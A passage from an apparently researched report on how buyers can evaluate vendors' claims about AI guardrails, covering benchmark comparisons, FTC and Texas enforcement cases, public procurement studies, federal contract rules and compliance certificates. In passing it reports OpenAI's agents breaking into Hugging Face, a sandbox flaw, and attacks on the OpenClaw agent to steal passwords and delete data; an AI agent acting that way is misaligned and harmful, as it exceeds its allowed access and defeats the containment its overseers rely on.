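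DKnownAI Guard's lead was also small. It blocked ten more harmful items than Lakera Guard and allowed one more harmless item than the AWS product. If DKnownAI and Lakera missed entirely different harmful items, a gap of ten or more would occur by chance over a fifth of the time, even if the two were equally good. The lead would be more convincing if Lakera missed everything DKnownAI missed plus ten other items, but Li and colleagues do not say how far the misses overlapped. The lead on harmless items would disappear if reviewers had decided one item differently.

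The results also depend on the detection threshold used for each product. Li and colleagues counted an item as blocked by Azure if Azure reported harmful content at any severity above zero, but they counted Lakera's detections only when Lakera reported high confidence. With a lower threshold, Lakera would probably have caught more harmful items and blocked more harmless ones. The gap was ten items, so the choice of threshold could have decided which product ranked first for catching attacks.

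The 166 harmless items were all borderline cases that someone had previously labeled harmful, and none came from ordinary use, so a buyer can't use them to predict how many normal requests a product would block. Li and colleagues recognize this in their discussion, where they attribute low scores on these items to the data, not the guardrails. But in their conclusion they cite Azure's low score on the same items as evidence of a "common deficiency" in current guardrails.

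The comparison is still useful to a buyer because Li and colleagues published the counts, the sources of the items and the rules for scoring each product, which lets outsiders find these problems. A reader could not find them from a brochure that printed only "96.5%".

### GuardBench and IBM's publicity

Researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, which sells no guardrail, built GuardBench, a benchmark for comparing guardrails. It has 40 datasets, five of them new, with prompts in English, French, German, Italian and Spanish. According to IBM Research's *IBM's safety checkers top a new AI benchmark*, IBM's Granite Guardian models took six of the top ten places on GuardBench's public ranking. IBM's best four scored 85% or 86%, and the models from Nvidia and Meta, the only other companies in the top ten, scored between 76% and 82%.

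This is better evidence than the Beijing comparison because IBM did not choose the test or label the items. IBM also says it had not previously tested its models on some of the benchmarks. But IBM still chose whether to publicize the result, and a company that came twentieth would have had little reason to do so. The six places are also less impressive than they sound, because they went to versions of one product family, including two releases of the same 8-billion-parameter model.

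IBM's article doesn't explain what a score of 86% means. It gives no separate false alarm rate, so a buyer can't tell whether a model with that score missed harmful requests or blocked harmless ones. An average over 40 datasets can also hide a bad result on the kind of request that matters most to a hospital or bank.

At least 35 of the datasets already existed when the ranking appeared, and a developer could have trained on some of them. The guardrails that Young tested in 2025 scored lower on unfamiliar prompts, though one of IBM's models had the smallest drop.

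### Workado's 98%

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the federal law against deceptive advertising. It can demand a company's evidence for a claim, which most customers can't do. In 2025 it brought a case against Workado, which sold a tool for detecting AI-written text. The detector is similar to a guardrail in that it sorts text into two classes and its buyers need to know how often it is wrong.

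Workado claimed that its AI-text detector was more than 98% accurate on all types of text from programs such as ChatGPT and Claude. In *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI* (2025), the FTC alleged that the underlying model had learned to classify only academic writing, but Workado's customers mainly submitted marketing copy. The model was right about 53% of the time on non-academic AI-written text. Truth in Advertising's *2025 Deceptive Ad Trends* quotes further allegations that Workado had not built or trained the model and had never tested it on the kind of writing its customers submitted.

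The nonprofit's comparison of the 53% to a coin toss may be too harsh. The FTC describes the figure as the share of AI-written text that the model identified correctly. A detector that flagged 53% of AI-written text and only 1% of human writing would be much better than a coin toss, although it would still miss nearly half of the AI-written text. The FTC's published analysis doesn't include the share of human writing that the model flagged.

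If the allegations are right, Workado quoted a result that may have been true of academic abstracts and applied it to all kinds of text. It may also have believed the figure, since it relied on someone else's model and ran no test that could have corrected it. The FTC doesn't have to show that a company lied, because making a claim without adequate evidence can break the law. That standard suits markets where the seller may know little more than the buyer.

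Workado agreed to a settlement with no fine. It must have "competent and reliable evidence" for any claim about how well its detectors work, keep that evidence and post a description of it online within a day of making the claim. It also had to email eligible customers about the case and must send the FTC compliance reports. FTC commissioners gave the order final approval 3–0, and it lasts 20 years in most circumstances. The FTC's analysis contains no admission by the company.

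### Pieces Technologies' one in 100,000

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that summarizes patients' conditions and drafts clinical notes. According to Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton, at least four major Texas hospitals were sending it patient data in real time. The company advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000, where a hallucination is a false or misleading output. The law firm Troutman Pepper (2024) notes that Pieces also claimed a "critical hallucination rate" of less than 0.001%, which is the same figure.

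In September 2024 Paxton announced that an investigation had found that the figures were "likely inaccurate" and might have deceived hospitals. He did not publish a corrected rate, so outsiders can't tell how large he thought the error was. The company's claim would be hard for anyone to verify. To be 95% confident that severe errors occur less than once in 100,000 outputs, a tester would have to examine about 300,000 outputs and find none. Much of that work would require medical training when the outputs are clinical notes.

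The figure's meaning also depends on how the company defined "severe", since a strict definition leaves most errors out of the count. It depends on the unit as well. If an average note contains 100 statements, one severe error per 100,000 statements is one per 1,000 notes. The attorney general quotes the rate without a unit.

Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI* reports that the settlement requires Pieces to clearly disclose what its metrics mean or have an outside auditor substantiate them. Pieces must also tell customers about known risks and limitations, the data and models it used in training, and any misuse that could make errors more likely. It must disclose financial arrangements with people who endorse its products. The agreement lasts five years and includes no penalty.

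In a statement to The HIPAA Journal, quoted in *Texas Attorney General Resolves Investigation of GenAI Healthcare Technology Firm*, Pieces "vigorously denies any wrongdoing" and maintains that it reported its hallucination rate accurately. The company said the agreement concerned only how it reported that rate and did not mention the safety of its products. It also argued that the industry has no standard way to classify the severity of hallucinations in hospital summaries. If so, Pieces had little choice but to invent its own classification, but a hospital could not have compared its figure with any competitor's.

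### Evolv's weapons scanners

Evolv Technologies, a Massachusetts company, sells scanners that use AI to look for weapons on people entering a building. The AI here is the safety control rather than the possible source of harm, but the buyer has much the same difficulty, because a school seldom finds out about a weapon that its scanner missed.

According to the FTC, Evolv claimed that its scanners would detect all weapons, ignore harmless items, produce fewer false alarms than metal detectors and cut labor costs by 70%. More than 800 schools in 40 states had them. In October 2022 a scanner failed to detect a seven-inch knife that someone then used to stab a student. The school raised the scanner's sensitivity, and the false alarm rate rose to 50%, which means staff would have to search half of the unarmed students who arrive.

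A vendor can misrepresent such a scanner using real numbers. Raising the sensitivity finds more weapons but slows down the students walking through. An advertisement that combines the speed from a low setting with the detection from a high one describes performance that the scanner can't deliver at any single setting. In its complaint, as quoted by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, the commission says that calling the product a "weapons detection" system is "solely a marketing distinction" because it detects only metal.

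Evolv also advertised a report by a sports security center as the work of a "fully independent third party". *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (Ferguson, 2024) summarizes the allegation that Evolv helped the center design the test, worked with it to remove negative findings from the report and sponsored lunches at its conferences. This is a more serious problem for buyers than ordinary exaggeration, because a careful school would have looked for this kind of outside evidence.

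The settlement, announced in November 2024, bars Evolv from misrepresenting its products' performance or the results of any testing. It also let some schools cancel their remaining contracts, but provided no refunds. A 2021 Supreme Court ruling prevents the FTC from recovering money for past violations under the law it used to sue Evolv. Ferguson thought that even the right to cancel was at "the very edge" of the commission's authority, and Commissioner Melissa Holyoak dissented from that part of the order.

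Evolv (2024) admitted no wrongdoing and acknowledged no specific failure. It said the case was about "past marketing language" and that the FTC had not challenged the basic effectiveness of its technology. That is hard to reconcile with Ferguson's summary, which includes an allegation that the scanners did not reliably detect guns and knives at average settings. Evolv settled, so no court ruled on the dispute.

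Four months later, Evolv (2025) announced that 60 of the 65 customers who could cancel had kept their contracts, and that four of the 60 had bought more scanners. This is some evidence of satisfaction, particularly because the offer excluded schools that had run a trial of at least 30 days or had bought many scanners. But schools that canceled could not recover what they had already paid and would have had to find another way to screen students. Evolv lost about $445,000 a year from the five cancellations, less than 1% of its revenue, so the case gave other vendors little financial reason to be careful.

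### The FTC's approach in 2026

The FTC has become more cautious about restricting AI products but still brings cases over false claims about them. In July 2025, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan told the agency to review its orders and seek to change or cancel any that "unduly burden AI innovation". In December 2025, the FTC canceled an order against Rytr, whose writing tool could generate fake customer reviews. *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* (DiResta, 2026) explains that the commission no longer thought a company broke the law merely because customers might misuse its tool.

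The FTC has continued to prioritize false advertising. Fleischaker (2026), in *"Operation AI Comply" 2 Years Later*, counts more than a dozen FTC cases in 2025 over exaggerated or invented AI capabilities. Many involved claims made to other businesses, so the law also covers guardrail vendors that sell only to companies. The FTC has also charged suppliers that gave resellers deceptive marketing material. Ferguson, now the FTC's chairman, told a Senate committee in April 2026 that targeting deception encourages growth in the AI market.

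Most of the cases DiResta describes concern promised earnings or features that did not exist. Those cases brought larger penalties, including an $18 million judgment against Air AI over business opportunities it sold. None of his examples concerns a guardrail or a developer's safety training, but the Workado order shows how the FTC could handle a guardrail claim.

The agency can also check a precise claim more easily than a vague one. Workado got into trouble over a testable number, whereas American law generally treats a phrase such as "industry-leading safety" as an ordinary boast. If regulators punish only specific claims, some vendors will make vaguer ones, leaving buyers with less information than before.

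On July 1, 2026, the FTC proposed a policy that could affect safeguards more directly. It would warn AI companies that steering a system's outputs away from accuracy for undisclosed reasons may deceive customers. A company could break the law by misrepresenting how often its system gives wrong answers, though a wrong answer would not by itself be a violation. A company could protect itself by disclosing its aims clearly and outside the fine print. Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly* reports that the warning extends to companies that alter outputs to comply with AI laws in Colorado and other states.

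Critics object that the FTC's proposal would let the government decide what is true. *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal* (Noble and Tsukayama, 2026) urges the agency to withdraw it and focus on protecting consumers. Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026) compares it to the FTC's 1978 attempt to restrict television advertising to children, after which Congress limited the agency's powers.

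The proposal could give developers a reason to prominently describe safeguards that change what a model would otherwise produce, which would benefit buyers. But it could also lead developers to weaken those safeguards if they feared that regulators would call the changed output a distortion. A plain refusal seems less exposed to this risk than an answer that leaves something out without notice, because the user can see the refusal.

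### Danger as advertising

Some critics accuse AI companies of exaggerating their models' dangers rather than their safety, since a developer that calls its model dangerous is also telling customers and investors that it is powerful. OpenAI held back the full version of its text generator GPT-2 for nine months in 2019, citing the risk of misuse, and some researchers called this a publicity stunt. In 2021 the historian Lee Vinsel coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a company's inflated claims about its technology and adds alarm. Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research team, argued in 2023 that large companies were encouraging fears of human extinction to win regulations that would burden their open-source competitors.

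The weapons benchmark results help explain how a warning can work as an advertisement. Ren and colleagues found that the models with the most hazardous knowledge were nearly always the most capable ones, so a developer that reports a high danger score is also reporting high ability. Companies that sell protection have a simpler reason to emphasize danger. Before Li and colleagues present their comparison of guardrails, they describe at length how attackers could use flaws in OpenClaw, a popular AI agent, to steal passwords and delete data. The flaws may be entirely real, but readers who worry about them are also more likely to buy guardrails.

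A warning can be true even if the company issuing it has a motive to exaggerate. GAO, which has no AI product to sell, found that chatbots could help plan attacks, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. A developer that delays or restricts a model also gives up sales, and California is now using OpenAI's own disclosures against it in court. Warnings are more credible when they cost the company money, although worldwide publicity from a short delay may make up for the lost sales.

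A developer can warn that its model is dangerous and still exaggerate how well its safeguards work. Few hospitals would buy a model whose developer said only that it was dangerous. The profitable message is that the model is extremely powerful and that the company has it under control, and a company can exaggerate both claims. Buyers may even assume that precautions work because they are elaborate. They need separate evidence for each claim, because a test of how dangerous a model is doesn't measure how well its safeguards contain it. For example, OpenAI could have obtained an accurate score on ExploitGym without learning that its sandbox had a security flaw.

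## What do vendors tell public agencies, and how do the agencies use it?

The FTC can demand a company's evidence for a claim, but a city buying an AI product has to ask for it and may not get it. Public agencies ask more formally than many buyers, often on standard forms. Researchers have studied these forms and interviewed both the people who fill them in and the people who read them. They found that vendors readily explain what a product is for but often leave out how well it works, and that agencies often buy the product anyway.

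### The steps of a purchase

For *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2024) interviewed 19 employees who oversee AI purchases in seven US cities. The cities buy AI through procedures designed for all goods and services. Safety evidence can be introduced at several stages of a full purchasing process.

| Stage | What the agency does | What it can learn about safeguards |
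|---|---|---|
| Tender | Describes its needs and invites proposals | Only what it thinks to ask for |
| Questionnaire | Asks vendors about training data, testing and known limits | The vendor's own account, if the vendor agrees to give one |
| Scoring | Rates the proposals and watches demonstrations by the finalists | How the product performs when the vendor is presenting it |
| Contract | Settles the price, data rights and who pays for damage | Whether the vendor will accept duties to report incidents or allow audits |
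| Renewal | Decides whether to keep the product | How well it has worked, if anyone measured |

In one city, ten employees gave each vendor a score from 1 to 15 on criteria such as its project plan and its team's qualifications, then invited the top three to give live demonstrations. A vendor can win this kind of contest without showing how often its product fails, unless the criteria cover failures.

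City technology staff also review software, but they mostly check whether it is secure, easy to use and compatible with their other systems. They tend to assume it does what its makers programmed it to do. That assumption is reasonable for a payroll program but not for a chatbot, which can give a false answer while running as designed. One team bought a chatbot service without discussing the risk of false answers with the vendor.

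Cities that ask for figures may not be able to interpret them. A privacy specialist told Johnson and colleagues that her department requested performance measures but couldn't tell whether the results were good. Vendors tested their products on their own private data, so staff couldn't compare one vendor's figure with another's.

Employees also had to sign a contract before they could use a paywalled product. Once problems appeared, several regretted the terms they had negotiated, but cities often did not renegotiate. One city that was struggling to reach a vendor discovered that its contract allowed only five support calls.

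### Purchases that skip the steps

Johnson and colleagues conclude that cities acquire most of their AI without a formal tender. They base this on interviews, not a count of purchases, so the true share is unknown. But employees described many ways around the full process:

- Staff can buy cheap products with a city purchasing card if the price is below a set threshold.
- They can sign up for free tools and low-cost trials. One city's pilot of generative AI cost $5.
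- Companies, foundations and universities donate products.
- A city can "piggyback" on a contract that another government has already negotiated, often without adding terms of its own.
- Vendors add AI features to software that the city already uses.

Cost thresholds save effort when expensive purchases are also the risky ones, but an AI tool's price is a poor guide to the harm it could do. A city that reviews only purchases above $25,000 would review a $30,000 order of office furniture but not 50 chatbot subscriptions at $20 a month, which cost $12,000 a year, even if employees paste residents' medical details into the chatbot. A technology manager in one city said his department had little power to control or even see purchases below the city's threshold.

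AI features added to software are harder to avoid, because the city may depend on that software. Employees in several cities struggled to turn them off in software they needed. Another city stopped paying for Zoom because it was uncomfortable with the AI notetaker.

Three of the seven cities had set up a separate AI review, which can cover free tools as well as large contracts. The review works best when reviewers can stop a purchase. One technology director asked a vendor for basic information about its model's performance, and the vendor said this was "proprietary". That answer was unacceptable under her city's policy, so she didn't buy the product. Reviewers elsewhere lacked this power, and many purchases went ahead even though the vendor had not met the city's standards.

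A vendor that can refuse to answer and still make the sale has little reason to publish a bad result. Grossman and Milgrom predicted that sellers would disclose even bad results because buyers would assume the worst of those that stayed silent, but here that process may never start.

The interviews took place between December 2023 and June 2024, when many cities were only beginning to write rules for AI, so practice may have improved since. Johnson and colleagues also found participants through personal contacts, and their sample leans toward large cities. Smaller cities may do worse, since the employees who felt least prepared tended to work there.

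### What 39 vendors disclosed

A group of state and local governments formed the GovAI Coalition in 2023, partly to get better answers from vendors. Its AI FactSheet is a standard form with 23 open-ended questions about a product's purpose, training data, testing, performance and governance. The coalition now has more than 600 public-sector members and publishes completed forms in a searchable registry. The coalition's reviewers mainly check the forms for completeness rather than accuracy.

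In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) analyzed 39 completed forms and interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies. They scored the forms with a rubric from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights nonprofit. A score of 1 means the vendor gave little or no relevant information, 2 means partial disclosure and 3 means substantive disclosure. Two researchers scored each answer separately and settled disagreements by discussion.

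| Topic | Result for the 39 forms |
|---|---|
| Intended use and its limits | 16 received the top score |
| Governance | Most received the lowest score |
| Training data | 22 received the lowest score, 10 the middle score and 7 the top score |
| Testing | 21 reported no performance results and received the lowest score |

Of the 21 vendors that gave no results, 18 mentioned a measure, such as accuracy, without giving a number. Some vendors that did give a number didn't explain the test behind it. One reported "90% response accuracy based on internal testing". If the vendor had asked its product 50 questions, the true accuracy could plausibly be from 79% to 96%. With 5,000 questions, the range would be 89% to 91%, though only for questions like the ones in the test. None of the 39 vendors reported a result from a publicly available dataset, so outsiders could not repeat any of the tests on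 the same data.

The scores measure how much vendors disclosed, not whether it was true, so a vendor could have earned a 3 with false figures. The sample is also small and limited to companies willing to fill in the form. It probably makes vendors as a whole look better than they are, since a company with nothing to report is less likely to volunteer. The forms cover AI products in general, so the results don't show how well any particular safeguard works. But if a city can't find out how often a product gives wrong answers, it is unlikely to find out how often the product's guardrail misses a harmful request.

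### Why the answers were thin

Many vendors and some agency staff treated the form as a place to showcase the product. One vendor hoped to "maximize the eyeballs" on its entry in the registry. A public employee said they wanted only an explanation of how the product solved a problem, without technical detail. Vendors who saw the form this way answered questions about performance with business benefits, such as a 70% to 90% reduction in the time it takes to write a report, which doesn't measure whether the report is accurate.

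Others wanted to use the form to assess quality. The coalition had presented it as a source of evidence that a product is safe and suits an agency's needs, and most vendors interviewed supported more rigorous evaluation in principle. But few forms contained enough detail for this. Agencies often relied instead on general security certificates, which don't measure how a model behaves.

A third purpose was to begin a working relationship. One agency employee recalled a vendor that gave imperfect but honest answers because it trusted the agency not to use them as a "gotcha". The agency and the vendor then kept talking and improved the system together.

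Vendors said they withheld details partly because they assumed competitors would read their answers. Public records laws can force an agency to release what a company writes to it, and the coalition publishes many of the forms anyway. Vendors also worried about protecting their intellectual property and about legal risk, especially if they had no large legal department. One vendor said it would not describe its methods because "that's our edge".

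These concerns justify secrecy about methods better than secrecy about results. Keeping a vendor's instructions to its model secret protects the vendor's investment, because a competitor might copy them. A competitor can't copy much from an error rate, but it could quote a bad one in its own sales pitch, so withholding results mostly protects the vendor's sales.

Some vendors also couldn't answer, because many build their products on another company's model, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, and don't know what data it was trained on. They could still test the finished product, so this explains the low scores on training data better than it explains the missing performance results.

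### The case for the form as a conversation starter

Kuehnert and colleagues think the form is still worth having. They argue that agencies should stop treating it as an assessment and use it to start a conversation with vendors, because a vague answer shows an agency what to ask next. For example, one vendor wrote that it managed bias through "a mandatory human review process". An agency could ask who the reviewers are, what they check and how often they reject the system's output. The rejection rate matters because reviewers can approve most of the dangerous actions they see, as Anthropic's testers did.

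They advise the coalition not to certify products based on the form alone, and recommend combining it with outside audits, trials in a test environment and evaluations that agencies run themselves. They also suspect that other voluntary disclosures, such as model cards, have similar problems.

The argument is reasonable, but the evidence for it is mostly what participants said about their relationships. Kuehnert and colleagues did not measure whether agencies that asked follow-up questions received better evidence or made better purchases. They also worked with the coalition's leaders and took part in its meetings, which gave them unusual access but also a closer connection to the form than an outsider would have. In the earlier interviews with city employees, some vendors answered openly. One explained the limits of its drone technology, which helped a city avoid using the drones where they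 were inaccurate. But employees told many more stories of vendors that refused basic requests. A conversation helps only if the vendor has evidence to share and the agency can walk away. (Three researchers worked on both studies, so the two are not fully independent.)

### When the buyer can change only the results

Many agencies learn little more about a product after they have bought it. Johnson and colleagues describe a city that wanted to know whether its gunshot detection system still worked. The vendor gave it no results or advice on how to test the system, so employees invented their own measures. Some cities welcomed this work, but seven of the 19 employees thought vendors should do it.

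An agency that finds a problem may also be unable to fix it. In *Fairness Theatre*, McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in the early warning systems that colleges use to predict which students won't finish their programs, so that advisers can offer help. Colleges usually buy these systems under contracts that generally forbid them to inspect or change the model. If the model treats some groups of students unfairly, the college can do little except add its own safeguard by adjusting the predictions afterward.

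The researchers couldn't experiment on a real vendor's model, so they built a substitute from the records of 168,550 students at a public college in Ontario. They treated it as a black box and applied six published methods for making predictions fairer, using 42,138 records they had set aside for testing. Before any adjustment, the model predicted success for 91.6% of international students and 75.6% of domestic students. It also missed many who needed help, predicting success for 56.3% of the international students and 43.8% of the domestic students who did not finish.

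| Method | How it adjusts predictions | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| GetFair | Moves the passing score for everyone | Small changes, with the gender gap in predicted success almost untouched |
| Decoupled classifiers | Rescales scores separately for each group | Changed 23 predictions for age and none for gender or residency |
| Reject option | Switches borderline predictions to favor the smallest group | Widened the gap in predicted success between international and domestic students from 16 to 21 points |
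| Modification with bias scores | Flips predictions until a chosen gap is small enough | Nearly closed one gender gap, but the share of struggling students it missed rose from 56% to 84% for women and from 41% to 73% for men |
| Bias mitigation | Uses a second model to find and correct biased predictions about the smallest group | Made the existing residency gap wider, and missed 77% of struggling international students instead of 56% |
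| Group-balanced conformal prediction | Sets a separate passing score for each group | Nearly equalized predicted success, but flagged about half of all students, too many for advisers to help |

The fourth method shows how a college could be misled. It nearly equalized how often the model recognized students who would succeed, at 99.8% for women and 99.5% for men. A manager who watched only that measure would see a clear improvement. But the method did this by predicting success for almost everyone, so most of the students who needed help dropped off advisers' lists. McConvey and colleagues use the term "fairness theatre" for cases like this, where the figures on the college's dashboard improve while the errors that affect students stay the same or get worse. They don't think anyone intends to deceive. The college has adopted a real safeguard and measured it honestly, but the measure doesn't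 track the result the college wants.

Two of the methods made the residency gap worse because the researchers' versions assumed that the smallest group was the disadvantaged one. International students were the smaller group, but the model already predicted success for a larger share of them than of domestic students. When the researchers set the reject option method to favor the group with the lower predicted success rate, the gap narrowed to 8.6 points, but the model missed 49.9% of struggling domestic students, up from 43.8%. With the same correction, the bias mitigation method changed nothing.

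The contract keeps each side from getting useful knowledge that the other has. The vendor knows which student data the model uses, what counts as success and what the designers trained the model to optimize. The college knows its students, its legal duties and how many people its advisers can see. Neither can easily use what the other knows, so the college can't trace an unfair prediction to its cause, and the vendor doesn't see how its scores affect advisers' work.

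The study can't show how much of the failure is due to the contract, because McConvey and colleagues did not compare their results with those of a college that could retrain the model. They acknowledge that each failure also has a technical explanation. Mathematicians have proved that when groups finish at different rates, no method can satisfy all the common definitions of fairness at once, whoever controls the model. The researchers also couldn't check whether their substitute makes the same errors as the vendor's system. They expect the general problems, such as methods that misjudge which group is disadvantaged, to recur elsewhere, but not the exact figures.

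### US federal rules

The federal government has more bargaining power than a city or a college, and its rules require more testing. Vought (2025), in *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*, told most federal agencies how to buy AI. Russell Vought directs the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees how agencies spend money. His memorandum covers contracts that agencies put out to tender from September 30, 2025, and extensions of older contracts after that date. Its main provisions on evidence are:

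- Agencies must test products before choosing one, "to the greatest extent practicable".
- Contracts must let agencies regularly monitor a product's performance, risks and effectiveness.
- When agencies run independent evaluations, they must use data they have defined themselves. The data should resemble real use, and the vendor should not have access to it.
- Vendors may run the tests instead, but agencies must watch closely and, if practicable, get enough detail to verify or reproduce the results.
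- Contracts must not stop an agency from sharing a vendor's test methods and results internally.

Hidden test data addresses a weakness in vendors' figures. Young found that guardrails can do much worse on unfamiliar prompts, and an agency that tested with its own prompts could discover such a drop before signing a contract. However, Vought sets no minimum catch rate and does not require vendors to report how often their safeguards fail. The memorandum also protects sharing only within government, so a city considering the same product may never see the results.

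Some of the gaps that cities reported also appear in the federal rules. The memorandum exempts common commercial products with AI embedded in them, such as a word processor that suggests text. Agencies need only consider requiring vendors to give notice before adding AI features to a product under contract. Testing is required only where practicable, so a busy agency could decide that it isn't practicable.

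The same day, OMB issued a second memorandum about how agencies use AI. It sets minimum risk practices for "high-impact" AI, which includes systems whose output is the main basis for decisions about someone's benefits, safety or civil rights, according to Lee, Huffman and colleagues (2025) in *OMB issues first Trump 2.0-era requirements for federal agency AI procurement, use*. Agencies can waive the practices, but they must report each waiver to OMB and disclose it publicly, according to JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies*.

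In 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts for many federal agencies, added a contract clause on large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. The clause took effect on October 19. According to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), it applies when a language model is a material part of the product and handles government data. Contractors must report a material violation of the clause within 72 hours. They can use contract terms, documented checks and signed statements from subcontractors to show that they comply.

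The clause mainly protects the government's data. A contractor could meet its data-protection duties with a chatbot that keeps every document confidential but readily helps a user plan an attack. As proof, the clause mostly requires paperwork about precautions rather than measurements of how well they work.

One part of the clause does call for better evidence about the model. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) describes how this part combines notice of a model change with access to the replacement and a chance for the buyer to test it. This matters because a replacement can behave very differently from the model the buyer first tested, as Anthropic's comparison of Mythos 5 with newer models showed.

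Even the federal government had to compromise with vendors. Crowell's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) reports that the June draft of the clause excused contractors from documentation duties that would expose trade secrets. GSA had also dropped an earlier demand for the right to use a contractor's system for "any lawful Government purpose". Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and others still had major objections (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). The final version included changes that some industry groups had requested (Robles, 2026, *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*). Some of these changes may have been sensible, since the clause would protect nobody if good vendors refused to sign it. It is too early to know how agencies will enforce the clause, and GSA still has to turn it into a permanent regulation.

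### Do private companies buy differently?

Much less is known about private buyers. The city and FactSheet studies included no interviews with private customers, and companies seldom publish their questionnaires or the answers they receive. The evidence from public agencies can therefore suggest what might go wrong in a private purchase, but not how often it does.

Companies probably share some of these problems with public agencies. Their employees can also sign up for free tools, and their software suppliers also add AI features. A vendor can't tell a bank or a city what data went into another firm's model if it doesn't know, or how often its own product fails if it has never measured that.

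Other problems may be smaller for companies than for public agencies. A company can sign a confidentiality agreement and receive test results that the vendor wouldn't put in a public registry, and it can negotiate without following public tender rules. A large bank may also have the staff to run its own tests and enough money at stake to insist on them. A small business has few of these advantages and, like a small city, may have to accept the vendor's standard terms.

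Private buyers can also copy public contracts. Zava recommends that companies ask for the federal terms on notice, access and testing when they renew a contract, but warns that they may not have GSA's bargaining power. This is one commentator's advice, and it doesn't show that companies have tried this or that vendors would agree.

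## Do certificates and compliance checklists show that a safeguard works?

Public agencies that got little detail from AI vendors often relied on general security certificates instead, and many private companies ask for the same certificates. A hospital buying a chatbot might receive a SOC 2 report, an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and a statement that the vendor follows the NIST AI Risk Management Framework. All three could be accurate even if nobody had measured how often the chatbot's safeguards fail.

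### What each document attests

SOC 2 is the most common attestation report for software firms. The company describes its system and lists its controls, which a licensed accountant tests. A Type I report covers whether the controls are suitably designed on a given date, and a Type II report also covers whether they operated over a period, usually several months. The controls can concern security, availability, confidentiality, privacy or the reliability of the system's processing.

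Amy Pawlicki of the AICPA, the American accountants' institute, explains in the Journal of Accountancy article *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know* that SOC 2 is not a certification, because each report covers different things. She says it provides the same level of assurance as a financial audit. But that assurance covers only the controls in the report. If a vendor lists "a guardrail screens every message" as a control, the accountant can confirm from settings and logs that the guardrail was on, but doesn't have to find out how many harmful messages it let through unless the vendor made a catch rate part of the control.

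ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and internal reviews a company uses to govern its AI. An outside certification body checks that the system is in place. The company must plan how it will test its AI and keep records, but the standard sets no minimum score on those tests. Two vendors could both hold the certificate even if one's guardrail caught 97% of harmful requests and the other's caught 60%. *$300M/year SOC 2 for AI* (Asplund, 2026) describes the standard as becoming the "SOC 2 for AI companies" and lists Microsoft and Anthropic among the firms getting certified.

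The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023 as voluntary guidance on how to govern, map, measure and manage risks. The guidance includes evaluating systems for safety, which in principle is close to what a buyer needs. However, NIST doesn't certify that companies follow the framework, and a statement that a vendor does is usually the vendor's own opinion.

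| Document | Who vouches for it | What it attests | Did anyone measure how often the model's safeguards fail? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 Type II report | A licensed accountant | The controls that the company described existed and operated during a set period | Usually not, unless a listed control includes such a measurement |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | A certification body | The company has a system for managing its AI | Possibly the company did, but the certificate doesn't give the result or require a particular one |
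| Statement of NIST alignment | Usually the vendor | The vendor believes it follows the guidance | Possibly the vendor did, but no outsider need have checked |

### The Delve allegations

A SOC 2 report is even weaker evidence if the accountant didn't do the work. In 2026, anonymous critics alleged this about reports prepared through Delve, a startup that promised its software would get companies through SOC 2 and similar reviews in days.

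In late December 2025, an anonymous email told hundreds of Delve's customers that a publicly accessible spreadsheet linked to their confidential audit reports. A group of customers downloaded the files and published an analysis in March. DeepDelver (2026), in *Delve*, alleges that Delve wrote the auditors' conclusions itself and that the audit firms signed them without checking. The group reports that:

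- 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports contained the same sentence about security software on employees' devices.
- All 259 Type II reports gave the same results for the same tests, including a sentence with a missing word.
- Some drafts already contained the auditor's verdict although the customer had not yet described its systems.

The count of 493 reports comes from a search for one sentence, although later accounts often describe the reports as nearly identical. Shared sentences can be innocent, since companies often start from a template, but the test results are harder to explain. All 259 Type II reports listed cybersecurity insurance as a control, then recorded that the auditor could not test it because no cyber incident had occurred. But an auditor can check whether a company has insurance by reading the policy. The reports also recorded that none of the 259 companies had made a significant change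 to key staff or their roles. If each had even a 5% chance of such a change, and the changes were independent, the chance that none had one would be less than two in a million.

The files still don't prove what the auditors did. Delve's chief executive, Karun Kaushik, described the files as drafts. If the auditors later did their own tests and replaced the text, the final reports could be sound. An investigator would need those reports and the auditors' working papers to find out.

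Delve denies the allegations. According to The American Bazaar, the company said that it issues no compliance reports, that its customers can choose their own auditors, and that what the group called fake evidence was a set of templates. TechInformed reports that Delve also offered customers free repeat audits. The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026) reports that the founders called the posts a "coordinated smear campaign" by a malicious actor. Y Combinator, the startup program that had backed Delve, removed the company from its directory. Infinity Compliance (2026) reports that Kaushik then apologized for operational gaps during rapid growth and said the company had a new network of auditors. Neither the removal nor the apology establishes fraud. Chio's opinion article *SOC 2 Is Broken. The Delve Scandal Is Showing Us How* (May 21, 2026) noted that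 the allegations remained unproven.

DeepDelver's account of its writer's employer is more credible than its claims about Delve's motives, because the account embarrasses the people telling it. The employer had no time to rewrite policies it knew were inaccurate, so it adopted them anyway. It then sent customers a security questionnaire with false answers, and staff "kept [their] mouths shut". Quite a few customers never looked at the report. Others asked to see the penetration test (an authorized attempt to break into a system), but the employer had never had one done. It lost several deals during these reviews.

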